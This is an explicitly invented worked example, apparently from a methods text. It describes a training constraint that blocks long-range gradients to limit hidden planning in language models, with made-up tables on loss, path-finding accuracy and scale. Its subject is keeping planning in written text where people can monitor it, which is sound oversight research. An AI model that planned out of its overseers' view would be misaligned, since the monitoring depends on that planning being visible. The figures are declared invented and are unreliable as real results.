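This example, including its results, is invented. A developer wants to make hidden preparation easier to study, so training blocks gradients to hidden states more than 256 tokens back. Each position can then learn to prepare only for positions up to 256 tokens ahead.

The developer tunes each design separately, then trains five ordinary and five constrained models on the same data, each with 1.4 billion parameters. Their losses on the same held-out text differ as follows.

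| Slice, fixed in advance | Share of tokens | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 100% | 0.002 |
| Key tokens that depend on distant text | 1.4% | 0.02 |
| First steps of written plans | 0.05% | 1.2 |
| Other tokens | 98.55% | 0.001 |

The average penalty has a standard error of 0.0017 nats, so it could easily be zero, and the constraint appears harmless by this measure. But the loss on the first steps of written plans has risen by 1.2 nats, so the typical probability the model gives the right step is less than a third of what it was.

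The graded task has 1,600 path-finding problems at each level. Each problem has 20 arms, so guessing is right 5 per cent of the time. Every prompt is about 1,000 tokens long, and the models must name the first step without writing any reasoning. The developer also trains five ordinary models on a slightly smaller budget so that their loss matches the constrained models'.

| Steps needed | Ordinary, equal compute | Ordinary, equal loss | Constrained |
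|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| 3 | 74% | 73% | 58% |
| 4 | 50% | 49% | 27% |
| 5 | 24% | 23% | 9% |
| 6 | 7% | 7% | 5% |

At one step the models are equal, so the constrained models can still look things up. At six steps all the models are close to guessing. A test that used only those two levels would have shown almost no difference. At four steps, the gap at equal loss is 22 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 16 to 28, including variation between seeds. The constraint therefore does damage that higher average loss doesn't explain.

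The constrained models still do worse than the ordinary models when given repeated attempts. On a separate task similar to Countdown, the ordinary models solve 31 per cent of the problems at the first attempt and 80 per cent within 100 attempts, while the constrained models solve 22 and 52 per cent respectively.

After fine-tuning on 1,000 four-step problems, the ordinary models solve 70 per cent of new ones, while the constrained models solve 55 per cent with the constraint in place and 64 per cent without it. Some of the ability was either already present or easy to learn, but the constrained models still do worse in both cases.

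Finally, the developer repeats the comparison at two other sizes, matching the loss each time. They do five runs of each design at the smaller size but only two at the larger.

| Parameters | Average penalty (nats) | Three-step accuracy, ordinary and constrained | Steps at 50% accuracy, ordinary and constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.001 | 47% and 33% | 2.9 and 2.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.002 | 73% and 58% | 4.0 and 3.3 |
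| 7 billion | 0.002 | 96% and 88% | 5.6 and 4.4 |

On three-step problems, the gap is smallest in the largest models, which have nearly perfect scores. But when measured in steps, the gap triples from 0.4 to 1.2, although two runs are too few to be sure of the 1.2 figure.

The developer reports that the constraint has no detectable effect on average loss but reduces latent planning at every size tested, and that the reduction may grow with scale. When the models are allowed to write out their search, both designs solve at least 98 per cent of the problems at every level. Someone who wanted a cheaper model with the same abilities would reject the constraint, but a developer who wanted planning to appear in the text, where people can monitor it, might accept less latent planning.
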